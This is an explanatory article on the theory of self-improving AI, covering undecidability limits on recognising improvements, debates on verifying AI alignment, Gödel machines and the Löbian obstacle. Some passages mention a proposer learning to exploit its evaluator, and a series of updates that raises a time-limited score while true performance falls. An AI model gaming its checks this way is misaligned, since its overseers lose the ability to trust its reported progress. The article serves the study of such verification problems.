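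Zhang and colleagues make a separate, empirical judgement that current language models fall short of the threshold. They describe the models as having "quasi-introspection" and point to three limits. Models have no established access to their own weights, each pass through the network performs a bounded amount of computation, and statements such as "I am uncertain" may only imitate training text. The experiments they review conflict. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on that behaviour did, whereas Song and colleagues (2025), who studied 21 models' judgements about language, found no privileged self-knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also argue that self-improvement soon levels off, but some of their main evidence dates from 2023 and 2024 and is a weak guide to the models of late 2026.

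### No algorithm recognises every improvement

A program that can read and rewrite all of itself still has to decide which rewrites to keep. The obstacle is the *halting problem*, the task of determining whether a program eventually stops on a given input, for every program and input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. If one could, Kleene's theorem would give a program that applies the algorithm to itself, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever".

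Recognising improvements is at least as hard. Suppose a checker could always decide correctly whether a successor is better than the incumbent. Give a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. Let the incumbent always output 0. For any program m and input w, write this successor:

1. Run m on w.
2. If that run ever stops, output 1.

The successor is an improvement exactly when m stops on w. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

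Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove the same result with a successor that runs the checker on itself. If the checker accepts the successor, the successor outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the checker rejects it, the successor outputs 1, and the checker has blocked an improvement. They regard this as the formal counterpart of a proposer learning to exploit its evaluator. They show that the result also holds for a checker that uses randomness and errs at most a third of the time, and for one whose code is secret, since a successor that defeats the checker exists even if nobody can find it. Their theorems don't cover a human reviewer, who is not an algorithm in their sense.

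*Rice's theorem*, proved by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, extends the result to almost any question about behaviour. Take any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The proof resembles the one above. Suppose that a program that never produces an answer lacks the property and that program q has it. Build a program that first runs m on w and, if that run stops, behaves like q. The new program has the property exactly when m stops on w. (If the program that never answers has the property, the same argument works with the roles reversed.)

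The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which a checker can verify by counting. It also doesn't apply directly to an edit that only makes a program faster, because the edited program computes the same function.

A checker can often confirm violations of a requirement more reliably than obedience to it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a program that must never perform a forbidden operation. A checker can confirm every violation by running the program until the violation occurs, but no comparable method confirms every case of obedience. One of the paper's programs tests even numbers in turn and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still unproved when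 Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. The program passed all its tests, which ran for up to a million steps. When the requirement is that a program eventually answer every request, no method can confirm either every case of obedience or every violation.

### What a time limit changes

The proofs rely on programs that may run for any length of time. If "better" instead means "outputs 1 within T steps", a checker can run each candidate for T steps and see whether it outputs 1. Moser and colleagues show that, with limits on running time and on the number of proposals, exhaustive testing accepts only candidates that score higher under the limit and finds one whenever the proposals include one. The self-referential successor no longer works because it would have to run the whole search before answering, which takes more than T steps.

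This guarantee applies only to the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises at every step while the number of tasks the program eventually solves falls. With four tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved after the limit | Never solved | Score under the limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
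| Second | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each update speeds up one task and breaks another. The checker cannot detect the loss because it always stops before the slow answers arrive. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

Checking a program up to a time limit can also take a lot of computation. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about the first T steps must spend nearly T steps on some program. In a demonstration, eight checkers each faced a program written to defeat them, and all seven that took shortcuts failed. Random programs were much easier to check. Of 2.2 million, 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the greatest length tested, an 8-step test missed 30.2 per cent and a 16-step test missed 2.9 per cent. A 128-step test missed none at any length. These results may not apply to a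 process that keeps whatever passes the checker, because it is searching for programs that pass and its proposals may not resemble random ones.

### Does undecidability rule out safe self-modification?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no truly general system can be permanently certified as safe. The argument represents self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into its successor. It assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on the current program's behaviour, that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never answers is unsafe and has an unsafe successor. Under these assumptions, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule preserves its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting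 certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

The theorem is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A proof may exist for a particular program even if no algorithm works for every program. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every input with an even number. The modification rule looks at the current program's answer to input 0. If that answer is a multiple of 4, the next version adds 4 to every answer. Otherwise, the next version answers 1 to every input. This rule meets the theorem's conditions, since it makes some safe programs unsafe, including the one that always answers 2. Now start with the program that always answers 0. The next version always answers 4, the one after that always answers 8, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, yet a short proof by induction shows that every version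 is safe.

The same approach extends beyond this narrow system to a powerful program inside a simple wrapper. The wrapper runs the program for at most a million steps, doubles whatever number it produces, and returns 0 if it hasn't finished. Every answer is even no matter how the inner program rewrites itself, as long as the wrapper lies outside the inner program's write surface.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose this kind of construction for AI. They accept that nobody can verify arbitrary systems and recommend building systems from components and operations with proven properties. One of their designs passes each output of a model to a judging function and substitutes an approved default if the judge rejects it. The final output always satisfies the judge, provided that both model and judge always finish. They acknowledge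 that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. Nobody has a function that checks whether an output does no harm as easily as one can check whether a number is even.

The title of the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), overstates the result. A program that always halts can still accept infinitely many inputs, and no algorithm can decide for every such program whether any input produces a bad answer. If inputs have a fixed length of L bits, a checker could try all 2ᴸ of them, but at 100 bits there are already about 10³⁰ inputs. Melo and colleagues also note that an agent that calls a model in a loop can lose a guarantee that held for each individual output.

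Gumbau Mezquita replies that checking one finite machine is possible in principle, but no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite machines. This is also true, but a developer needs a proof only for the machine they build and the successors it is allowed to install. Gumbau Mezquita concedes the main point when discussing containment, acknowledging that the theorem may no longer apply if the system can use only a small, fixed set of modifications, though this restriction would reduce its capacity to improve.

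Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a verifier that finishes can inspect only a bounded part of a system's behaviour, so some unsafe system will behave well on that part. This seriously limits testing, but it doesn't apply to proofs, which are based on the code and can cover infinitely many inputs at once. For example, we can tell from the doubling wrapper's code that its answers are even, without running it.

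Relying on proof excludes some good programs. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can work if there is a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing unsafe. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's core, works this way by admitting only programs it can prove safe. But any sound set of rules leaves out some safe program of roughly the same length as the rules, and crude rules leave out many more. In small finite models, the rule "contains no forbidden operation" admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. A self-improving system may therefore have to reject real improvements because it cannot prove that they are improvements.

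### When a learner can do without its teacher

Lu (2026) proves in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* that a system cannot escape these limits by rewriting its improver. Lu first lists every outside source of answers that the system may consult, such as a database or a teacher. The system may then revise its solver, evaluator and improver any number of times, provided that an algorithm with access to those sources could carry out the whole process. Any yes-or-no task that the process can decide was already computable from the same sources, because a single fixed program can simulate the entire history, including each replacement of the improver. A new source can extend the range of tasks, but it must then be added to the list.

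This result does not limit speed or usefulness. A system can keep storing answers and getting faster forever while staying within the same class of computable tasks. The result also does not mean that a system already knows how to do every task in the class. It may need a teacher to find out which of many computable rules is the right one, and Lu asks when it can safely stop consulting that teacher.

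In Lu's example, a hidden rule looks at the last three binary digits of a number, adds up some of them, and answers 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose the rule uses the ones and twos digits. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, but a different rule, which uses only the fours digit, would give the same three answers:

| Query | Ones, twos and fours digits | True rule (ones + twos) | Rival rule (fours) |
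|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The query about 6 adds nothing because the answers for 3 and 5 already determine its answer. If odd sums count as 1 and even sums as 0, adding the digits of 3 and 5 gives the digits of 6. The three queries therefore have *rank* two, meaning only two are independent. Each independent answer halves the number of possible rules, so the answers for 3 and 5 reduce the original eight to two. Asking about 6 would eliminate neither. Asking about 1 instead would leave only the true rule, and the learner could then answer for every whole number without the teacher.

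Lu proves more generally that, for rules of this kind, a learner can safely remove its teacher exactly when its queries cover every independent direction in which inputs can vary. With r such directions, r well-chosen queries are enough, and no method can guarantee success with fewer. The learner can keep rewriting the program that proposes queries, because a protected check replaces redundant proposals with useful ones.

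The learner also needs a *completion specification*, reliable information about what would count as a complete set of queries. In the example, the specification is that only the last three digits matter. If the eights digit could matter too, the learner might be wrong about the number 8. Lu shows that no algorithm can produce such a specification for every program that defines the relevant features of the inputs. For any program, we can define a single feature of the number n that equals 1 if the program stops within n steps and 0 otherwise. This feature is easy to compute for each n, but an algorithm that could always tell whether it ever equals 1 would solve the halting problem. The specification therefore has to come from knowledge of how the task was designed, or from a proof about the particular case.

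The guarantee also requires a teacher that is always right. With three independent queries, every combination of answers fits one of the eight rules, so a single wrong answer leads the learner to a wrong rule, and no contradiction reveals the error.

Lu's experiments compare six ways of deciding when to remove the teacher. The rules had 8, 12 or 16 digits, and most inputs came from a restricted set that never varied in two of the independent directions. The remaining 10 or 1 per cent, depending on the condition, came from the full range. The aim was an error rate of at most 2 per cent. The results below are percentages of 600 trials.

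| Stopping rule | Removed, 10% full-range | Removed with error above 2%, 10% full-range | Average labels used, 10% full-range | Removed, 1% full-range | Removed with error above 2%, 1% full-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random example per digit | 100% | 65.33% | 12 | 100% | 12.83% |
| Two random examples per digit | 100% | 33.83% | 24 | 100% | 0% |
| Stop when predictions settle | 99.83% | 32.17% | 27 | 100% | 0.67% |
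| Pass a statistical test on new examples | 88% | 0% | 1,033 | 90.67% | 0% |
| Wait for random examples to cover every direction | 76% | 0% | 29 | 4.83% | 0% |
| Ask a known complete set of queries | 100% | 0% | 12 | 100% | 0% |

The learner whose predictions had settled was often wrong because it had rarely seen the inputs that would have changed them. A solver that is right on the restricted set but wrong about the full rule gets half of the full-range inputs wrong. Its overall error is 5 per cent when those inputs make up 10 per cent of the total, and 0.5 per cent when they make up 1 per cent. In the second case, the solver meets the 2 per cent target after the teacher is removed, even though it still gives some wrong answers. The known set of queries did best because it used the completion specification. The statistical test did not need that specification. It used about 1,000 labels,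 but this is not the minimum, since Lu's version did not reuse the test labels for learning.

A second experiment tested whether it helps to keep revising the program that chooses the queries. Every method produced a perfect solver after the same number of queries, so Lu compared the share of inputs whose answers were already certain, averaged over the course of the queries. With 12 digits, after different inputs became common, a fixed program averaged 9.4 per cent and a self-revising one averaged 49.7 per cent. A simple method that chose each query afresh from the current sample reached 53.2 per cent with far less computation. Before the change, the self-revising program had accepted edits that raised its score on sampled inputs, but its true coverage was the same as the fixed program's.

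## How does a Gödel machine decide to rewrite itself?

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will bring more utility than carrying on without it, whereas the self-revising program in Lu's experiment judged its edits by a sampled score. The Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. Schmidhuber proposed the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and was still revising the account in 2006. The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 used self-referential formulas to show the limits of formal proof.

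### The machine's memory and goal

A Gödel machine has a single life of T cycles, where T may be unknown. Its memory at cycle t is a string of bits, s(t), and Env(t) is the state of the world outside. In each cycle, the hardware performs one elementary operation according to a fixed law F:

s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1))

Several parts of the memory have names:

- *time* holds the number of the current cycle. Only the hardware can change it.
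- *x* holds inputs from the environment.
- *y* holds outputs, such as control signals for a robot.
- *p* is the software. At the start, it consists of a problem solver, e(1), and a proof searcher.
- *proof* holds the proof under construction.
- *switchprog* holds a candidate program for rewriting p.
- *switchbit* is 0 until the machine decides to run switchprog.

The initial solver can be any ordinary learning program, good or bad. It deals with the outside world while the proof searcher runs in parallel. The usual goal is to maximise the expected reward from the present cycle to the end of the machine's life:

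u(s, Env) = E_μ[r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here r is the reward in a given cycle, and E_μ is an average weighted by the probabilities μ of the world's possible reactions. The designers may not know μ, but they specify a set M of distributions that contains it. They can choose a different utility function, such as worst-case reward. The formula needs no separate term for the cost of thinking, because proof search uses cycles of the machine's lifetime, which the formula already counts.

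### Axioms and proof instructions

The software contains a formal system with six classes of axioms:

- *Hardware axioms* describe how each instruction changes the memory. For example, one might state that the address of the next instruction goes up by 1 unless the program jumps elsewhere.
- *Reward axioms* give the value of inputs and the cost of operations. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
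- *Environment axioms* restrict how the world can respond. They may allow any computable probability distribution or describe a completely predictable world.
- *Uncertainty and string-manipulation axioms* supply arithmetic, probability theory and rules for reasoning about strings of bits.
- *Initial-state axioms* give the contents of the memory at cycle 1, including the software itself. Kleene's theorem explains why this isn't circular.
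- *Utility axioms* define u.

The proof searcher tests short programs called *proof techniques*. A technique can read any part of the memory, and it uses six special instructions to build a proof.

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| get-axiom(n) | Adds the nth axiom to the proof |
| apply-rule(k, m, n) | Applies the kth inference rule to theorems m and n and adds the result |
| delete-theorem(m) | Removes theorem m to free memory |
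| set-switchprog(m, n) | Copies bits m to n of the technique's working memory into switchprog |
| state2theorem(m, n) | Turns the present contents of bits m to n of the memory into a theorem |
| check() | Tests whether the last theorem licenses a rewrite and, if so, starts it |

No other instruction can alter the proof, so a technique cannot insert an invalid step. If it tries to apply a rule that doesn't fit, the searcher interrupts it.

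The state2theorem instruction is unusual because it produces theorems by observation. In Schmidhuber's example, a proof technique calls it at cycle 7,770,000 to read bits 6 to 9. The result is a theorem that these bits were 1001 at cycle 7,775,555, since checking the memory and reading the clock took 5,555 cycles. The machine can therefore use what it has learned about the world in its proofs. The instruction has no effect if reading the bits would change them, as it would for the reading procedure's own position counter.

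### The target theorem

A rewrite requires a proof of a *target theorem*, which has this form:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The symbol ⊕ means "with this bit replaced". Both sides describe the same memory and the same world at cycle t₁, except that switchbit is 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The theorem states that running the current switchprog at t₁ has higher utility than leaving the software alone.

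The cycle t₁ has to lie slightly in the future because checking takes time. When a technique calls check(), the machine goes through these steps:

1. It tests whether the last theorem in the proof has the required form.
2. It works out whether it can set switchbit to 1 before the clock reaches t₁. If not, the proof has come too late and the search continues.
3. It sets switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to switchprog.

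Suppose a machine runs for 1,000 cycles, and at cycle 200 its solver earns 1 unit of reward every 10 cycles. A candidate switchprog would take 100 cycles to run, during which the machine would earn nothing. It would then install a solver that earns 1 unit every 5 cycles, deleting the proof searcher to make room. Switching would earn 700/5 = 140 units. Not switching would earn 800/10 = 80 units if the machine never found another rewrite. In that case, the target theorem is true, and a proof of it would permit the rewrite.

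Now suppose that the unmodified machine would provably find a better rewrite at cycle 300, with no overhead and a return of 1 unit every 2 cycles. Not switching at cycle 200 would then earn 100/10 + 700/2 = 360 units. This is more than the 140 units from switching, so the target theorem is false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. The machine therefore keeps its slow solver for another 100 cycles, although a faster one is available.

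The first rewrite would earn less than waiting even if it kept the proof searcher. If the search paused during installation and found the free rewrite at cycle 400, switching would earn 100/5 + 600/2 = 320 units. But if the machine would find the free rewrite only at cycle 850, waiting would earn 650/10 + 150/2 = 140 units, the same as the original switch. If the free rewrite would come any later, switching at cycle 200 would be better.

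### Global optimality and the meta levels

A greedy rule would accept any rewrite that beat the current solver, so it would have chosen 140 units over 80 and missed the 360. The Gödel machine's rule isn't greedy because the right-hand side of the target theorem covers everything the unmodified machine would do later, including its later rewrites.

Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* assumes that the utility function can be formalised and that the formal system is consistent, meaning that it cannot prove a contradiction. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine runs a switchprog after proving a target theorem, starting it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This follows because, with switchbit at 0, the machine continues its search and may run any later switchprog that it can justify. If waiting for one of these had higher expected utility,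 the target theorem's inequality would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

Consistency alone does not guarantee the theorem's conclusion, because a consistent system can still have false axioms, such as a wrong description of the hardware. In the theorem, "globally optimal" means only that rewriting now is better than waiting for the machine's own searcher to find an alternative. A solver that earns 1 unit in every cycle may exist, but it does not affect this comparison if the searcher would never find it. A machine with a poor searcher can therefore make "globally optimal" rewrites that a machine with a better searcher would reject.

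A relaxed version of the design replaces > with ≥ in the target theorem, so the machine changes itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse. In the case where the free rewrite comes at cycle 850, the machine can switch under the relaxed rule but not under the strict one. The optimality theorem then guarantees only that starting the switchprog is at least as good as waiting. Schmidhuber illustrates the relaxed rule with an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 pm, half an hour before the shop closes. The agent can easily prove that it should set off now, and it can leave the details of the route for later.

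In a Gödel machine, one proof covers a rewrite's effects on all later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need an endless series of supervisors, each checking the one before. Schmidhuber writes that the meta levels "are collapsed into one". For example, a rewrite that speeds up the solver but damages the proof searcher may lead to harmful rewrites later. The expected reward on the left-hand side of the target theorem already accounts for that harm.

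Many kinds of change can pass this test. The machine might give the solver a larger share of computing time, add useful theorems to its axioms or have the solver run experiments. A machine with a life of 100 years might prove that spending 10 of them building faster hardware would be worthwhile. If its environment rewards only repeating one action forever, the machine might delete its proof searcher and become what Schmidhuber calls "dumb".

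### How the searcher looks for proofs

Schmidhuber's initial searcher lists proof techniques, which are programs that generate proofs, instead of listing the proofs themselves. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, but a short program can generate a long proof. Each technique w has a probability P(w), which is smaller for longer techniques. In phase i of the search, the searcher runs each technique with P(w) ≥ 2⁻ⁱ for at most 2ⁱP(w) steps, then undoes that technique's changes to the working memory.

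Suppose the technique that will prove a target theorem has a probability of 1/8 and needs 1,000 steps. Its allowance doubles with each phase, from 1 step in phase 3 to 1,024 in phase 13, where it succeeds. Since the probabilities of all techniques add up to at most 1, phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps. All 13 phases together take fewer than 2¹⁴ = 16,384 steps, not counting the work of undoing changes.

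More generally, the search takes at most a constant times as long as the successful technique would take on its own. Computer scientists call this an optimal *order* of complexity, or O()-optimality. The constant is proportional to 1/P(w) and can be enormous. For a technique defined by 100 two-way choices, 1/P(w) is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. After its first success, the machine can save time by spending half of each new search on techniques that begin with the one that succeeded most recently.

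This method adapts *universal search*, which Leonid Levin introduced in 1973 for problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Universal search is also O()-optimal, but it cannot change itself, so its constant factor never shrinks. Schmidhuber considers values far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰ typical for this constant. Universal search also has to test candidate solutions, which is impossible when the goal is lifetime reward, because testing a single way of behaving would take the machine's whole lifetime. A Gödel machine tries to prove how such tests would turn out instead of running them.

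Marcus Hutter's algorithms from the early 2000s are closer to the Gödel machine because they also search for proofs. HSEARCH looks for programs that provably solve a well-defined problem within a known time, and spends most of its time running the one with the lowest proven time bound. It takes at most slightly longer than the fastest provably correct program, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the input. This constant covers the proof search and may be enormous.

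AIXI(t,l), Hutter's other algorithm, maximises reward. Before it acts, it examines every proof up to length L and collects programs of at most l bits that provably never overestimate their future reward. This takes time proportional to L·2ᴸ. In every cycle, it runs each collected program for up to t steps and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate. Even if l is 50, there may be about 10¹⁵ programs to run before each action.

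Unlike either of Hutter's algorithms, a Gödel machine can rewrite its proof searcher and remove any computation that it can prove unnecessary. It could even use AIXI(t,l) as its initial solver. In a world where the best plan is to keep pressing a lever, a short proof might show that the machine should abandon AIXI(t,l)'s long preparation and start pressing. However, the machine gains this advantage only if its original searcher finds the first target theorem. If that searcher's constant overhead is too large, the machine's lifetime will end before it can rewrite anything.

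### Limits and Schmidhuber's replies

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore ignores some useful rewrites, even with unlimited computing power, and in some constructed environments it can never prove a target theorem. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) also links such cases to Rice's theorem. Schmidhuber argues elsewhere that Rice's theorem matters little in practice, because it concerns infinite domains and a machine with a limited life deals with a limited number of events.

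Schmidhuber's general reply is that if a rewrite cannot be proved useful, "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt changes based on evidence, without proving anything. Schmidhuber's earlier *success-story algorithm* also relies on evidence. It lets a learner modify itself and later undoes modifications that were not followed by faster reward. Learners using it solved a complex task through self-modification alone. Schmidhuber regards the Gödel machine as much more powerful in theory, but a method that only measures results can keep a useful change that nobody can prove useful.

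Schmidhuber rejects the objection that proofs have no place in an uncertain world, because the target theorem concerns *expected* utility and the machine therefore only needs axioms about probability. With state2theorem, it can also include its observations in a proof. The hardware can be unreliable if the axioms describe how often it fails, although theorems about its behaviour then hold only with some probability. The axioms therefore have to specify in advance which worlds are possible. Wu and colleagues consider proofs of increased utility difficult to obtain for systems that learn from noisy data.

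Finding a proof may also use more resources than the rewrite is worth. Schmidhuber points out that the machine only has to determine which utility is higher, not calculate either one exactly. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, for example, the machine may be able to prove that the change is worth a few cycles of a long lifetime without knowing the total reward. But nothing guarantees that such proofs are short enough for a machine with limited resources to find.

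Michael Zhang, a PhD student at Toronto, objects that assuming such a proof searcher "almost feels like cheating". He argues that if a Gödel machine would amount to general AI, building one must be at least as hard as building general AI, and the proof searcher must be the hard part. He is right about a machine that works in a reasonable time. The searcher in Schmidhuber's paper is easy to write down, but the difficulty is making it run fast enough.

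### The 2026 equivalence theorem

Zhang and colleagues describe an introspective self-improvement program that simulates itself, evaluates the simulation and writes its successor. They prove that one version of it is equivalent to the Gödel machine. In that version, the evaluator accepts only if the record of the simulation contains a valid proof of a target theorem whose deadline, t₁, has not passed. The modifier searches for proofs in the same order as Schmidhuber's searcher. It applies switchprog if it has a proof and otherwise leaves the program unchanged. The program takes the axioms and the utility function as additional data.

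The two designs are *rewrite-equivalent*, which means that their rewrites can be paired one to one under three conditions:

- Both systems start with the same code, apart from a fixed translation between formats.
- Each pair of rewrites produces identical new code.
- Between rewrites, both systems give the same outputs for the same inputs.

This equivalence is stronger than being able to compute the same functions, which any two general-purpose computers can do, but weaker than a step-by-step match. A Gödel machine runs continuously and can switch in the middle of its work, while the introspective program proceeds in stages, many of which change nothing. The equivalence ignores these idle stages.

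The global optimality theorem carries over because its proof depends only on the target theorem, not on which system proved it. But the result is largely built into the definitions, since Zhang and colleagues give their program the Gödel machine's own acceptance condition. They show that a Gödel machine can be written in their format, but the theorem gives no guarantee for other introspective programs, such as one that judges its successors by test scores.

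Rewrite equivalence also does not account for running time. Simulating one cycle of a program usually takes more than one hardware cycle, so a reward that depends on the clock could differ between two equivalent systems unless the clock counts simulated cycles. Zhang and colleagues guarantee that successors can still modify themselves, but only on viable trajectories, so the guarantee does not apply to a Gödel machine that deletes its proof searcher for good reason.

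### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber addressed the practical problem of building such a machine in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011) and a later paper, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*. Steunebrink described the state of the work in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). The design has a Solver, a Searcher that looks for provably beneficial changes, and a Scheduler that divides computing time between them. The Searcher can rewrite all three.

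How a running program can inspect and change itself at any moment was one technical problem that Steunebrink considered solved. His system, Sleight, runs code on a *virtual machine*, a program that imitates a computer. The code can read and alter its own instructions, its variables and the list of procedures it is in the middle of executing. Sleight divides execution into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them, which gives about 50 million opportunities for self-inspection per second on an ordinary desktop computer. A program in Sleight can easily cripple itself, but it can't crash the virtual machine.

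When a running program inspects itself, each step of the inspection may change what it is inspecting, which is the problem state2theorem has to avoid. By default, Sleight pauses a process while another examines it. It can also record the process's state and let the process continue immediately, so that a program can observe its own changes.

Older self-inspecting languages were designed around an imaginary infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one below. Sleight uses a single interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. A program takes a state off the stack to examine the level above and puts one on to start a new level. This gives the language a definite bottom layer, which a theorem prover needs to reason about what the code does.

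The proofs were still unfinished in 2013. Steunebrink was encoding a formal description of how Sleight executes code inside a program that Sleight was running. Theorem provers commonly assume that what they reason about doesn't change, and he didn't know how well existing ones would cope with active code that contained the prover and had limited resources. He was "not too optimistic" about starting such a machine and waiting for results. He was also working on AERA, a system meant to grow from a small seed program under human supervision. According to Zhang and colleagues, practical systems had replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical approximations by 2026.

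### What AI-written proofs change

To answer the objection that computers could not prove difficult theorems without help, Schmidhuber could cite proofs such as that of the four-colour theorem, which relied heavily on computer search. Language models have since made the objection much weaker. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

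Proofs about software are closer to what a Gödel machine needs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs, which total 180 million lines, in a project with the company Theorem (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Such work used to take experts years. The proofs concern compiled code, the instructions a processor executes. They rest on a formal model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, which has the same role as Schmidhuber's hardware axioms.

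These results suggest that a language model could propose proofs in place of universal search, the slowest part of the design. The global optimality theorem would still hold, because it applies to any initial proof searcher the designers choose. Nobody would have to trust the model, because the six instructions allow only valid steps in a proof. A model that has learned which proofs tend to work could avoid much of the enormous constant in universal search. Capable proof searchers now exist, which partly answers Michael Zhang's objection.

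A target theorem is still much harder to prove than the theorems about the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), those theorems rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks for 239 specified ways of calling the libraries, with inputs under 64 MB. They don't prove that a library is useful, or that one version will serve its users better than another.

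Part of the difference between proving memory safety and proving a target theorem is logical. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) describes how the specification language TLA+ expresses requirements such as "always P", which means that P is true now and in every future state. Memory safety has this form because it requires that the program never access memory it shouldn't. One can prove it by finding a condition that holds at the start, that every instruction preserves, and that rules out illegal access. This proof doesn't depend on what the program achieves. A target theorem compares two futures by the total reward over the machine's whole life, averaged over the possible behaviour of the world.

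The other part is specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and that writing these has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easier to produce. A formal definition of an illegal memory access can serve many programs. But to prove a target theorem about the shop's assistant, someone would have to formalise how much a helpful answer is worth and what customers might ask over the coming years.

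The machine also has to prove something about the future results of its own search. In the earlier example, switching at cycle 200 would earn 140 units. Suppose the axioms imply that no solver can earn more than 1 unit every 5 cycles, so the new solver is already as good as possible. This still doesn't prove the target theorem, because the searcher might find a rewrite to an equally good solver that takes no cycles to carry out. Finding that rewrite immediately would earn 800/5 = 160 units, and finding it at cycle 400 would earn 200/10 + 600/5 = 140. The machine therefore has to prove that its searcher wouldn't find such a rewrite by cycle 400.

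Some speed-ups avoid this difficulty. If a successor provably does everything the current program would do, only sooner, it will also make the same discoveries sooner, and the machine doesn't have to predict what they are. The proof then needs only a comparison of the two programs and an axiom that acting sooner never reduces the reward. If a rewrite changes which proofs the successor will find or accept, the machine must also show that the successor's theorems will be true, which runs into the Löbian obstacle.

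## Can a reasoning system trust a successor that reasons as it does?

A machine that acts only on proofs can check each proof it has found, but before it installs a successor, it has to rely on proofs that the successor hasn't found yet. Fallenstein and Soares study this difficulty in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), using a simplified relative of the Gödel machine. Their agent takes a *fallback action* by default, but a *suggester* may propose a different action. The agent takes the proposed action only if the suggester supplies a valid proof, in a formal system T, that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The suggester can also propose installing a successor.

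The agent can't approve a smarter successor by working out everything it will do. If it could predict those actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a longer review by Fallenstein and Soares, calls this the *Vingean principle*, and uses *Vingean reflection* for reliable reasoning about successors that respects it. For a successor of the same design, a short general argument seems to be enough:

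1. In any situation, the successor takes either its fallback action or an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. The successor therefore always does at least as well as its fallback action would.

If the agent can also prove that the successor's fallback is no worse than its own, it can approve the successor. Designers who trust T use the same argument to justify building the first agent. But the agent has to carry out the argument inside T, where line 2 becomes a series of formal statements, one for each statement φ:

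Prov(φ) → φ

Here Prov(φ) means "T proves φ", and the arrow means "implies". A system *trusts* T about φ if it can prove this implication. An agent needs the implication when it knows that a proof of φ exists but doesn't have the proof, since with the proof it could conclude φ directly. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs in the machine's own formal system. When the assistant reports a proof of φ, the machine can't conclude φ from the report. It has to check the proof line by line, although it already knows that the check will succeed.

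### Löb's theorem

In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved that a system can trust itself about a statement only if it can already prove that statement. More precisely, if T includes basic arithmetic and proves Prov(φ) → φ, then T proves φ. The proof uses three facts about provability:

- If T proves a statement, T also proves that it does so, because checking a proof is a finite calculation.
- T proves that whenever it proves an implication and its premise, it also proves the conclusion.
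- T proves the first fact about itself: Prov(φ) → Prov(Prov(φ)).

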